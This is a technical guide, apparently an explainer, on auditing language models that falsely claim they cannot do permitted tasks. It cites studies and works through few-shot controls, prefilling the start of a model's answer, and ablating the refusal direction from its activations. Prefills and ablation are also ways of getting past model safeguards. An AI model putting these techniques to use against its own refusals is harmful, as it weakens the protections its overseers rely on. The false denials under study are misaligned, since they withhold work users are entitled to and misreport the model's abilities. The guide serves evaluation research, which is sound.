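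The fixed code gave a real but mostly small advantage. On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.7 points higher with it when given five examples and 10.1 points higher when given fifty. On a sentence-completion task, the gap at fifty examples was only 0.8 points. Instruction-tuned models showed similar gaps. So did a 70-billion-parameter model, which is hard to reconcile with the growth that Pan and colleagues saw. However, learning from examples written in a word code is hard, and models may learn more from correct solutions in plain English.

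Work on models' internals also supports the distinction. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) for recognizing a task and for learning it. Disabling the recognition heads found on one task badly hurt accuracy on another task with different labels, while disabling that task's learning heads made little difference. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences from several random processes. Copying one internal vector from a sequence of process B into a sequence of process A made the model predict as if the sequence came from B.

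In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) used such vectors in full-sized language models. They recorded the activations produced by prompts with 16 examples, then scaled them up and added them back while the model answered new questions without examples. A library of mathematics vectors raised Mistral's mathematics score from 2.6% to 21.3%. The vectors contained no solutions to the new questions, so much of the skill must have been in the model. Some of the gain may also have come from the model giving answers in a form that the scoring accepted.

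Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that worked solutions seemed to improve recent models on school mathematics largely because the scoring program took the last number in each answer and missed results placed in a box. Once they corrected the program, models told only to reason step by step usually did as well as or better than models given worked solutions. Replacing half the words of the solutions with "XXX" did not hurt Qwen2.5-72B's performance. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did gain from worked solutions, and Cheng and colleagues think the examples gave them reasoning steps they struggled to produce alone. Worked solutions can therefore supply a skill to some models, even if they only show others how to lay out an answer.

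### Prompts with hundreds of examples

The more examples a prompt contains, the harder it is to say that it only elicited an ability the model already had. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of Llama-2 gained 36.8 points on average across five classification datasets when the number of examples rose from 10 to 1,000. When only a small set of examples was available, prompting generally beat LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same data. A long prompt can therefore give a model as much as a short training run, even though it doesn't change the weights.

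Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model mainly finds similar examples in the prompt and follows them. On a set of banking queries with 77 categories, one example chosen for its similarity to the new query beat one chosen at random by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples the advantage shrank to 4.9 points, presumably because a random set of that size nearly always contains a similar one. An audit therefore needs examples that are unlike the denied request. If that request is about a bomb, for instance, three examples about grenades are too similar.

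The stronger models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early on a similar task. Part of their gain came from learning which category names were allowed.

### Controls for few-shot examples

These results suggest a series of prompts, each adding a little more help. Suppose a model says it cannot count the letters in French number names.

| Examples in the prompt | What they add |
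|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| A haiku and a unit conversion | A pattern of accepting requests |
| Letter counts for English animal names | The method and the answer format |
| French numbers with shuffled counts | The language and the range of answers, with the correct pairs broken up |
| French numbers with correct counts | The correct pairs, from which the model might learn |

The auditor should report the first row where the model succeeds. Success after the haiku is much better evidence of an existing skill than success that comes only with correct French counts.

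Examples from a different task can still help by showing the model the answer format. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that worked answers to common-sense questions considerably improved a model's arithmetic when both tasks were multiple-choice. The gain was much smaller when the arithmetic needed a different type of answer. The auditor can isolate the effect of format by comparing unrelated examples in the denied task's format with unrelated examples in a different format.

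Shuffled answers work as a control because they remove anything that has to be learned from the pairs. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that could infer its task only from the examples. Its accuracy was 78.3% with correct labels and 49.6%, or chance, with shuffled ones. If a model still counts French letters correctly after seeing wrong counts, it did not learn the counts from the prompt. Failure is harder to interpret, since a capable model may follow the wrong examples. With drawings, the auditor can swap the captions on a kite and a teapot, but the pictures will still show how to build shapes from slashes and brackets, so the auditor also needs the unrelated examples as a control.

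Plotting success against the number of examples gives further evidence. A jump after one or two examples followed by a flat line suggests that the model recognized the task, while a steady climb suggests that it learned the task from the examples. But a single curve can mislead. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) found that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example it is, and that advice on how many to use does not always carry over to other selections and orders. Models also pick up accidental patterns in the examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that they began to associate labels with text length at around eight examples. Each point on the curve should therefore average results over several random sets of examples in several orders, with text lengths mixed.

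Drawing two curves is better still, one for how often the model attempts the task and one for how often its attempts succeed. If acceptance examples raise attempts from 2% to 90% while about 80% of attempts succeed throughout, the examples have removed a denial without changing the model's skill. If adding solution examples raises the success rate among attempts from 10% to 80%, the prompt has probably taught the model something. Studies of models whose hidden skill is known in advance, such as the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game and the Elicitation Game, can check whether prompting gives the right answer. If a model never attempts the task without examples, the second curve has no starting point, and the auditor has to estimate one from a matched task or get the model to begin an answer by other means.

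## Prefilling the start of the model's answer

If a model always says it cannot do a task, an auditor can get it to try by writing the first words of its answer. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the model writes everything after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. With a prefill, the auditor adds some words after that marker, such as "Here is the drawing:", and the model continues from there.

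Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* gives a harmless example of prefilling. The user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options. The developer starts the answer with "The answer is (", and Claude Opus 4.5 adds the letter C.

A model's activations depend on the tokens in its context, not on who wrote them. If an auditor starts the answer with "Here is the drawing:", each continuation is as likely as it would be if the model had written those words itself. This requires the tokens to match as well as the letters. Many tokens include the space before a word, so a prefill that ends with a space can split the text in a way that was rare in training. Anthropic's software rejects such prefills.

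### Why the first words matter so much

*Refuse without Refusal*, whose few-shot results appeared above, also includes a training experiment that bears on how early a refusal is settled. The researchers fine-tuned four base models, which have had no training as assistants, on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 about harmful requests. In one version, the answers to the harmful requests gave a stock refusal followed by the reasons for it, and in the other they gave only the reasons.

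The researchers then measured how spread out each model's probabilities were for the first token of its answer. The measure is entropy, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. On 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama-3.1-8B's entropy averaged 0.25 after training with the stock refusals and 0.84 after training without them. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens at 93% and 7% has an entropy of about 0.25, and an even choice has 0.69. The other three models showed the same pattern. On ordinary prompts, Llama's gap was much smaller, 0.62 against 0.76.

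Low entropy shows that the model gave one first token most of the probability, but not which token it was. The compliance rates help identify it. The Llama model trained with stock refusals complied with 39% of these harmless prompts, and the one trained on reasons alone complied with 71%. The refusal sentence reduced compliance most when it came first in the training answers. When the researchers moved it, compliance was 58% with the sentence in the middle and 60% with it at the end.

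The researchers tested which words in a prompt determined the first token by blanking out one word at a time and measuring how much the entropy changed. They inspected 79 harmless prompts by hand. The model trained with stock refusals reacted mainly to risky words in 48 prompts and to insignificant words in 24. The model trained on reasons alone reacted to meaningful words in 78. If false denials work in a similar way, a risky word such as "bomb" has much of its effect at the very start of the answer, and a prefill takes the model past that point. This is a conjecture, because the experiment covered refusals in general and did not use prefills.

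An auditor can't assume that a friendly opening will lead to compliance. In a further version, the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons for refusing, and compliance with the harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase itself isn't a refusal. That model had learned to follow the phrase with objections, so using it as a prefill would probably cause a refusal.

### Adding up the openings

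Every answer begins in some way, so a model's success rate is a sum over openings:

P(success | x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · P(success | x, o)

Here x is the request and o runs over all possible openings of a fixed length, such as five tokens. The first factor is the probability that the model begins with o, and the second is the probability that it succeeds after beginning that way.

As an invented example, suppose a model opens with an acceptance in 1% of its answers to a request for a bomb drawing, and draws well in 80% of those. Without prefilling, it succeeds this way in 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%, of its answers, and the chance of at least one good drawing in 100 samples is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Prefilling the acceptance puts it in every answer and leaves the 80% unchanged, so the success rate rises a hundredfold, to 80%, although the model draws no better than before.

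The other 99% of answers may add a little to the total, because a model sometimes helps after a denial. One model in *Refuse without Refusal* was asked how to shoot a goal in football. It replied that it had no physical abilities and could not perform such actions, then offered tips for practising. The researchers did not count that as a proper answer. If one denial in a thousand ended in a good drawing, the total in the invented example would rise only from 0.8% to about 0.9%.

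### Comparing forced and unforced answers

The sum lets the auditor check a prefill. The auditor can send the same request many times without a prefill and keep the answers that happen to open with the chosen words. Those answers should succeed as often as the prefilled ones, apart from sampling error, because in both cases the model is continuing the same text. A clear gap means that something else differed, such as the sampling settings or how the auditor scored the answers.

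This check takes many samples when the opening is rare. In the invented example, 3,000 samples would yield about 30 acceptances. If 24 of those led to good drawings, the rate would be 80%, plus or minus roughly 14 points. The 30 acceptances would also differ in wording, while the prefill uses only one wording, so the two rates should be close but need not be equal.

Pooling several requests can bias the comparison, because requests that draw unforced acceptance may also be easier. Suppose half the subjects in a test are easy, and the model accepts them 2% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time. It accepts the hard half 0.1% of the time and then succeeds 50% of the time. With equal numbers of samples for each subject, nearly all the unforced acceptances come from the easy half, and 88% of them succeed. Prefilled answers cover both halves equally, so 70% succeed if the prefill does no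 harm. The 18-point gap then comes entirely from the different mix of subjects. The auditor can remove the bias by comparing the rates subject by subject, or by weighting the prefilled results by how often each subject drew an unforced acceptance.

If prefilled answers succeed much more often than answers given to the same request without a prefill, the prefill may contain part of the solution, as "Here is a round bomb with a burning fuse:" does. This result is more worrying than prefilled answers succeeding less often.

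If the model never agrees to do the task without a prefill, the auditor has no unprefilled answers to compare with the prefilled ones. A matched task that the model does accept, such as one asking for cats, can partly make up for this if the auditor checks whether the same prefill makes the cats better or worse.

### How much a prefill supplies

The probability of a prefill also limits how much it can have helped. Information theory measures the improbability of a text in bits:

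cost(o) = −log₂ P(o | x)

A prefill the model would have written half the time counts as one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. The 1% acceptance counts as 6.6 bits. For a prefill of several tokens, the total is the sum of the bits for each token, based on its probability given the tokens before it.

One route to success can't contribute more than the whole sum, so the cost puts a floor under the model's unaided success rate:

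P(success | x) ≥ 2^(−cost) · P(success | x, o)

An 80% success rate after a prefill of 6.6 bits means that the model succeeds at least 0.8% of the time without the prefill. Only a few hundred samples should be enough to produce the drawing, so it is within the model's accessible support.

Suppose the auditor also types the first lines of the drawing, using forty tokens that the model gives a probability of about a quarter each. Each token adds about 2 bits, bringing the total to about 87. If the model then finishes the drawing 80% of the time, the guaranteed unaided rate is less than one in 10²⁶, which is too low to be useful. Those lines might also have fixed the outline and proportions, leaving the model only the easy part.

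A prefill with high surprisal doesn't necessarily help the model. "Splendid, one bombe surprise coming right up" might have a surprisal of 40 bits because the model would almost never use that wording, but it contains no information about how to arrange slashes and brackets. Surprisal is an upper limit on the help, so the auditor still has to read the prefill to see what it gives away. A short, ordinary opening keeps that limit low, and the auditor can find one by copying the words the model uses to start its cat drawings.

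An auditor with the weights can read off the probability of each token. Without them, the auditor has to estimate the probability that the model accepts the task by sampling answers without a prefill and counting the acceptances. If there are none in 1,000 samples, the acceptance rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so acceptance has a surprisal of at least 8.4 bits.

### How prefilled answers go wrong

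The denial can return after the prefill. A model might continue "Here is the drawing:" with an apology and a statement that it can't create images, since the word that set off the denial is still in the prompt. Such relapses lower the success rate after the prefill, but they are not failed attempts at drawing, so the auditor should count them separately from botched drawings. A longer prefill might keep the model on the task, but it would supply more bits and perhaps more of the solution.

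A prefill can also cause a model to produce a made-up result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it could not search GitHub for rotten fish was correct, but a prefill such as "Here are the top repositories:" would probably have replaced it with an invented list. The multiple-choice prefill about the ant has a milder form of this problem, because it leaves the model almost nothing to write except a letter. A model with no knowledge of Latin would be right about a third of the time by guessing, so the auditor has to compare the score with chance.

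Prefilling can lower the quality of an answer by starting it in a way the model would not have. It may also keep the model from reasoning first. On Claude models that accept prefills, Anthropic turns off extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, whenever a request includes a prefill. No error message appears, so an auditor could miss the change. A model that said it could not do a task with thinking on would then be tested with thinking off, and might fail a hard task, such as counting letters in French numbers, for that reason alone. A failed prefill is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Auditors can measure how often prefilling misses a skill by trying it on password-locked models, whose hidden skills are known.

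### Whether models recognise words they did not write

If a model notices that somebody else began its answer, it may behave differently than if it had begun the answer itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They started with 1,527 questions and kept those on which a model chose the same option in all seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text favouring the option the model had not chosen into its reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had been inserted.

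Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never denied writing its own text. Four of the eight models tested almost never noticed the insertion. Detection depended heavily on the question, and with the most helpful prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Models also went back to their usual preference, often without reporting the inserted text. When that text was the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its own choice without flagging the insertion in 12% of cases. In 28%, it went along with the insertion but said afterwards that it had not written that text. Across all models and conditions, noticing an insertion was almost unrelated to resisting it (correlation 0.08).

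Rewriting an insertion in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to flag it, but had almost no effect on how often models resisted it. Resistance depended strongly on whether the text went against the model's preference, in all eight models. Copying a model's own phrasing should therefore make a prefill harder for it to spot, but the model may still go back to denying that it can do the task. However, the experiment tested preferences about games, which differ from denials of ability. Its questions also had no right answers, so it can't show whether noticing a prefill makes a model's work worse.

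A model receives only tokens, with no record of who wrote them, so it can only judge whether it would have written them itself. Wang and colleagues found that models base this judgment partly on shallow clues. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages. Some models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. A prefill of few bits gives a model little evidence that someone else wrote it, because the model might well have chosen the same words.

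An auditor can't expect a model to say so when it notices a prefill. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement unprompted. Asking afterwards isn't reliable either. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that ten open-weight models said they had intended the prefilled answers 25.3% of the time on average.

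Warning the model beforehand also has a drawback. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the researchers told models there was a 50% chance somebody had written the start of their answer, and listed signs to look for. Wang and colleagues found that similar warnings made models detect and resist prefilled text more often, but also disown more of their own text. A feasibility test should therefore leave the warning out.

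### Where prefilling is still possible

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can prefill its answers, because they control all the text the model receives. Someone who uses the model through a provider's software may not be able to. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers, and only 23 passed their test for continuing a prefill. They went on to study three Claude models, two Gemini models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

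Before relying on a prefill, it is worth checking that the software applies it. In one test, the assistant's turn ended in the middle of a sentence, for example after "I prefer coffee because I", to see whether the model would finish it. Some models instead started afresh with a greeting or repeated the opening words. An auditor who skips this check might attribute to the model a denial that occurred because the software never applied the prefill.

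Anthropic used to encourage prefilling, and its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, calls it a "powerful technique". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, support ended with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, and prefilled requests to newer models return an error. Anthropic explains that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. One old use was avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic says clear prompting should now be enough for this because Claude has become better at refusing appropriately, but an auditor looking for false denials would need to test that claim.

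Few Claude models that accept a prefill are still available. Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gave notice on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Opus 4.5 too, and Haiku 4.5 is still active. Cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates.

Where a provider bars prefilling, an outside auditor has several partial substitutes:

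| Substitute | How it differs from a prefill |
|---|---|
| Quoting the opening in the user's message and asking the model to continue | The model can still deny the task, and it reads the words as a quotation |
| Writing an earlier assistant turn that accepts the task | The model starts a new turn and can change its mind |
| Asking in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, for the drawing alone | The instruction does not guarantee how the answer starts |
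| Requiring an answer in a fixed data format | The model can write its denial inside the format |
| Sampling many times and keeping the acceptances | Nothing forces the opening, so rare acceptances need many samples |

Anthropic suggests quoting an interrupted answer in a message that tells the model where its previous response broke off. In an audit, that message would be false unless the model had written the quoted words, so it is better to quote the opening of an answer in which the model did accept the task. Auditors can still invent an earlier assistant turn on the newer models, because Anthropic lets developers write any assistant message except one that comes last in the request. Both substitutes for prefilling change only what the model reads, so the auditor should report them as changes to the input and control for them as for few-shot examples.

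Repeated sampling needs no special access. At a 1% acceptance rate, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of at least one acceptance. The auditor can group the answers by opening, score them, and estimate the terms in the sum over openings without prefilling any of them.

Hidden reasoning makes those openings harder to interpret. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users can't switch off thinking on that model, and by default they don't see it. The first visible words may then only report a decision the model made while reasoning. Suppose the model accepts a drawing task when its reasoning has produced a good plan, and says it can't draw when it hasn't. It would often succeed at the tasks it accepted, but forcing it to accept after a bad plan would not improve the plan. Its success rate on accepted tasks would therefore overstate what it could have done when it said it couldn't.

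## Removing the refusal direction from the model's activations

A denial can return after a prefill because the word that triggered it is still in the request. An auditor with a copy of the weights can try to remove that word's influence from the activations. The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that deleting one direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests. They also found that adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests.

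Because the deletion weakens safeguards along with false denials, an auditor should keep the altered model private and give it only permitted tasks.

### Finding the direction and deleting it

One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that several studies below use, each activation has 5,376 numbers. Researchers record activations while the model reads requests it refuses and requests it answers, then average each group. The refusal direction r points from one average to the other and has a length of one:

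r = (mean refused − mean answered) / ‖mean refused − mean answered‖

Ablation replaces an activation x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x multiplies each number in r by the matching number in x and adds up the results. It measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that multiple of r from x. For example, if x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and x′ = x − 2r = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector x′ has no component along r, since r·x′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

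Removing r makes two activations identical if they differ only along r. If the activations for a request to draw a bomb and a request to draw a kite differed only along r, the rest of the model would process them identically. In practice they also differ in many other directions, so an ablated model can still draw a bomb when asked for one.

### Whether a deletion can add a skill

The argument for treating ablation as elicitation is that it adds little information to the model. Ablation uses the same vector r for every request, and r contains no drawing of a bomb or letter counts for French numbers. Few-shot examples and prefills, by contrast, can contain part of a solution.

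Unlike removing a direction, adding a vector can introduce content. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, added directions for absent objects to Gemma's activations while it captioned 108 photographs. The absent object appeared in 87% of the captions, compared with none before the intervention. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

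The vector r comes from data, and the choice of data matters. A vector computed from unrelated requests can hardly contain much information about drawing. But if an auditor tries 1,000 candidate vectors and keeps the one that yields the best drawing of a bomb, that choice supplies up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of help, much as keeping the best of 1,000 samples would. The auditor should choose r before running the denied task, or report how many vectors were tried.

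The deletion also changes everything the model computes afterwards, because later layers receive x′ instead of the x they were trained on. Setting the component along r to zero doesn't necessarily make a refused request look like an answered one. Suppose refused requests average +5 along r and answered ones average −3. An ablated activation sits at 0 and resembles neither group. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found refusal features which stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, so a deletion can also activate parts of the model that were inactive before.

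*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that researchers can build the same deletion into the model's weights, with a mathematically identical effect. The distinction between changing the activations and changing the weights is therefore partly a matter of description, and a good drawing from an ablated model is indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is strong if the deletion is unlikely to have supplied the skill, which seems a safe assumption for drawing.

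### What ablation does to other skills

A bigger worry for an auditor is that ablation might damage the skill under test. Nguyen and colleagues, whose prefill study is described above, checked this on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Ablating the refusal direction changed the score by less than a point in five of the models. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, but part of that drop may be chance, because a score based on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of almost 3 points. Ablating a random direction changed no model's score by more than 0.6 points.

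These results suggest that the models kept their knowledge, but the test required only single-letter answers, given within four tokens. A model can lose other behaviour without its score on such a test falling. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a clean refusal direction for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that the ablation had removed a good deal of harmless behaviour along with refusals, yet the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.3%.

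Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation did more damage on longer tasks. They tested four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH Mini). The ablated models did worse in all but two comparisons, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original score, so a model that had scored 60% would typically drop to between 42% and 57%.

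Answer length might explain part of the difference between the two studies. If ablation spoiled one reasoning step in a thousand, almost no four-token answers would be affected, but 26% of 300-step solutions would contain a spoiled step. This is a guess, since the studies also computed their directions differently. Both studies included Qwen3-8B, and its MMLU score rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.1%.

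Some ablated models also failed to finish their answers. On requests that all four reasoning models normally refused, GPT-OSS-20B left 2.4% of its answers incomplete before ablation. It left 39.9% incomplete after ablation with a direction taken from the end of the prompt, and 4.1% with one taken from the chain of thought. Some incomplete answers were endless loops and others were gibberish. An auditor has to count them separately, because they are neither denials nor real attempts at the task.

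This kind of damage makes a failed test hard to interpret. Suppose a model would draw a recognisable bomb in 10% of its attempts, and ablation lowers this to 7%. The chance of seeing no recognisable bomb in 20 attempts then rises from 12% to 23%, and it is higher still if ablation sends the model into loops. The auditor can measure the damage on a matched task, such as drawing cats, before and after ablation. If the model still draws cats well but draws bombs poorly, it probably has trouble with bombs. If its cats get worse too, the failure is only weak evidence that it can't draw bombs. The matched task needs to be about as long as the original, so an MMLU score can't replace it.

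### Deleting a random direction instead

When a denial disappears after ablation, the refusal direction may not have been responsible, because deleting any direction might have disrupted the model enough to change its answer. Researchers test this with a sham intervention, which applies the same formula to a vector that points in a random direction.

In their prefill study, Nguyen and colleagues compared how often a model claimed its own answers as intended with how often it claimed prefilled ones. A large gap means the model distinguishes the two. The researchers removed the refusal direction from the model's activations and, separately, each of ten random directions.

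| Model | Gap before | Refusal direction deleted | Random direction deleted (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 points | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 points | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 points | 2.4 | 17.6 |

For Gemma, the result points clearly to the refusal direction, but for Qwen3-14B, a random deletion closed the gap just as well. The two kinds of deletion still led to different claim rates. Qwen claimed 74% of both its own answers and the prefilled ones after the refusal direction was removed, compared with 85% and 88% after random deletions. Comparing only the gaps would have missed this difference, so an auditor should look at the rates separately.

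The size of the random effect is surprising, because a random direction in a space of d dimensions contains, on average, only 1/d of an activation's squared length. With 5,376 dimensions, that is about 0.02%. The refusal direction probably contains much more, since it was chosen because activations differ along it. Deleting a random direction is therefore a weak sham, and a fairer one would remove a comparable amount. Random deletion still changed the behaviour of three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), with a smaller shift in Gemma 3 12B, so it isn't safe to assume that a sham does nothing.

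The sham deletions can settle what caused a denial. If the model still says "I can't draw" after each of ten random deletions but stops saying it when the refusal direction is deleted, something along that direction was helping to produce the denial. Whether the model can draw is a separate question. If it draws a good picture of a bomb after a random deletion, the auditor has learned nothing about refusal, but the drawing is still evidence that the model can draw.

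### Whether "cannot" and "should not" share a direction

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful requests, which models decline because they should not help. An auditor checking for false denials wants to stop the model from saying "I cannot" when asked to do a permitted task, and it isn't obvious that removing the same direction would do this.

One difficulty is that the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests reflects both the harmfulness of the request and the model's refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two separately. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the formatting markers between the request and the answer, they clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings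 did not always match. Without those markers, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model could decline a request without representing it as harmful, as it must when it declines a harmless task for no good reason. It could also decline to draw a bomb because the word "bomb" led it to represent the request as harmful. Deleting a direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal might stop the refusal in either case, but it would not show the auditor which one applied.

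Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request, in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds were unsafe, while others asked for something beyond the model's abilities, treated the model as human, or left out information it needed. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and the directions for unsafe requests were more similar to each other than to the rest.

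Deleting the safety direction largely stopped the models from giving safety refusals. They still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were beyond their abilities, incomplete, ambiguous or addressed to them as if they were human. Saying "I cannot" therefore seems to depend partly on something other than the safety direction. However, most of the requests in the "beyond abilities" group really do exceed what these models can do, so their denials were mostly accurate. Deleting the direction might affect false denials differently.

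A direction computed from all 11 kinds together had a broader effect, reversing 70% to 87% of refusals on a pooled set of test requests, depending on the model. The safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals on the same set, which is hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' report elsewhere that safety refusals nearly disappeared. They scored whether the model refused, but not how good its answer was. If a model stops refusing a request that it cannot carry out, its answer will presumably be wrong or made up, so the direction that reverses the most refusals may also cause the most made-up answers.

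Adding one of these directions, instead of deleting it, can make a model say "I cannot" about tasks it did before, with the same weights. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, the three models refused 90% to 100% of a set of harmless requests, half of which they had refused beforehand. In these refusals, the models tended to stress that the task was impossible or that they had no power to do it. When the researchers added safety directions, the models talked about harm or illegality instead.

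The directions also overlap. Joad and colleagues split activations into simpler components, called features, and found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared. Some of these features seemed to stand for harmful content in one dataset and for missing abilities in another. Another language model wrote the descriptions of the features, so they are a rough guide.

On this evidence, deleting the usual refusal direction is more likely to stop the model from saying it cannot draw a bomb, a request that contains an alarming word, than from saying it cannot count letters in French numbers. None of these studies tested such a pair, so this is a prediction. If the model still says it cannot do the task, the auditor learns only that deleting this direction does not remove the denial. A direction computed from permitted drawing requests that the model declines and ones that it accepts would suit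 the audit better, provided that the final test uses subjects left out of both groups.

### When the denial was accurate

Like a prefill, ablation can suppress an accurate denial and cause the model to output a made-up answer instead. The effect on an audit depends on the task.

It doesn't matter if the model makes things up in a drawing, because any recognisable bomb it invents is still a drawing of a bomb. When the answer is supposed to report a fact, the auditor has to check that it is true, and should also include requests for which "I can't" is the only right answer. If an ablated model with no internet connection starts returning search results, its compliance with other requests is very weak evidence that it could do those tasks.

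### A test with a known answer

The best measurements of this problem come from experiments in which researchers put something into the model and then ask the model about it. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On some trials they add nothing. Because they know what they added on each trial, they can count correct reports and false alarms.

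In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that refusal training had taught models to deny having thoughts, and that this habit hid an ability to detect injections. They computed a refusal direction for Gemma 3 27B from harmful and harmless instructions, then removed it from the model's activations.

| What the model did | Before ablation | After ablation |
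|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported it and named the right concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported it without naming the right concept | 6.2% | 39.7% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The third row is the first minus the second. Detection rose almost sixfold, far more than the false alarms can explain, so the ablation must have revealed some real sensitivity. The result also shows that a direction computed from harmful requests can suppress correct answers about something harmless.

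After ablation, the model reported many more injections but was no better at naming the injected concept. It named the right concept in 43% of the injections it reported before ablation and 38% afterwards. Correct reports became more common, and so did reports that named the wrong concept or none at all.

A model can correctly name an injected concept without having detected the injection, because adding the "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely either way. Macar and colleagues therefore put more weight on detection. The added vector has no obvious link to the claim that somebody has injected a thought, so a model that answers "yes" when asked about an injection must be responding to the disturbance in some other way.

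The researchers repeated the experiment on four more models, from the Ministral, Yi, Qwen and OLMo families. Across all five models, the best gain in detection beyond false alarms ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points. Deleting a random direction of the same size mostly brought no improvement. These extra tests were rougher than the main one, because the researchers estimated detection from the model's preference between "yes" and "no" and ran only ten trials without an injection in each setting, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. In the main experiment, they had to use a weaker injection than usual because the ablated Gemma became incoherent at higher strengths.

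### What a false-alarm rate of 7.3% means

If half the trials contain an injection, about 90% of the ablated model's positive reports are right that something is there. If only one trial in a hundred contains one, 92% of the positive reports are false alarms, even though the model behaves exactly as before. The same problem arises when an auditor ablates a model and retests it on a long list of tasks it said it could not do. If most of those denials were accurate, even a small tendency to make up answers could produce more false successes than real ones, unless someone checks each answer.

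The false-alarm rate also depends on details that look irrelevant. The unablated Gemma gave no false alarms on trials numbered 1 to 10, but when the prompt numbered the trial 30, it reliably and falsely reported an injected thought about apples. An auditor should therefore measure a model's false-alarm rate with the same wording as the real test.

Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some features in Gemma make it more likely to answer "No", and they are most active when nobody has injected anything. An injection activates other features that suppress these "No" features. When the researchers restored the "No" features to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the features to their suppressed levels without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

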